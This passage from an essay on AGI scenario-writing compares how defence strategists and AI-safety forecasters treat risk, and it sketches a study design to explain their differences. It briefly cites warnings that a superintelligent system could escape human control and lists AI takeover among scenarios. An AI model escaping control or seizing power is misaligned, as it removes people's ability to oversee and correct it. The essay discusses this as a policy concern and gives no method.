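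In 2023, Pavel and colleagues set aside the question of whether AI threatened human survival. Two years later, a team with Pavel again as lead author included an AI takeover among its eight scenarios. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary in The Dispatch reposted by CNAS that December, is more explicit about the danger. It warns that a superintelligent system could give its designer enormous power or escape human control, and urges policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes. Root has since added misalignment to a RAND model of the race to AGI.

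Some AI developers have begun to sound more like defence planners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios about whether the United States and its allies stay ahead of China. The company warns that authoritarian governments could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale, and that little time is left to set the terms of the competition.

The two communities' subject matter has converged, but their methods have converged much less. In August 2026, CNAS still declined to judge whether or when AGI would emerge, while the AI Futures Project published another update to its forecast dates. They also still define success differently. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster without slowing progress, while many AI-safety forecasters consider a slowdown essential.

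There are two reasons to be cautious about the convergence. First, more people write about AGI than before, so the number of texts combining both approaches would grow even if their share stayed the same. Second, the sources are not independent. Zweibelson cites RAND's worlds, which refer readers to *AI 2027*, and the Future of Life Institute supported both the Capitol forum and IST's survey. Agreement within such a small network is weaker evidence that the danger is real than agreement among separate groups would be.

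### A study that could separate the explanations

A researcher could give 80 strategists and 80 AI forecasters the same facts about Clerk, the imaginary office model of 2029, and ask each person to write a short scenario about what happens next. The researcher would randomly assign each person one of eight sets of instructions, which vary whether the scenario is for officials or the public, whether it follows a state or an AI system, and whether it must include odds. Ten people from each background would receive each set.

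Afterwards each writer would divide $100 million between guarding against China and guarding against misalignment. This is a better measure than the story, because someone told to follow an AI system will naturally give it more to do. Suppose the strategists gave misalignment $20 million on average and the forecasters gave it $70 million. If the gap stayed at about $50 million regardless of the instructions, the most likely cause would be the writers' training or the beliefs that go with it. If the gap almost disappeared among those who had followed an AI system, the unit of analysis would matter more.

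Before anyone starts writing, the researcher should also privately ask each person how likely they think AGI is by 2030 and how long they expect takeoff to last. If the two groups gave similar odds, the missing dates in security scenarios would be a choice of form rather than a sign of different expectations. If people who expected a fast takeoff divided the money the same way regardless of background, Stephenson's explanation would be better supported than the other four.

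The researcher could not randomly assign people's training. People who already fear AI may be more likely to study it, so the groups might have differed before they chose a career. Asking students the same questions at the start and end of a degree in security studies or computer science would show whether the training had changed their minds.
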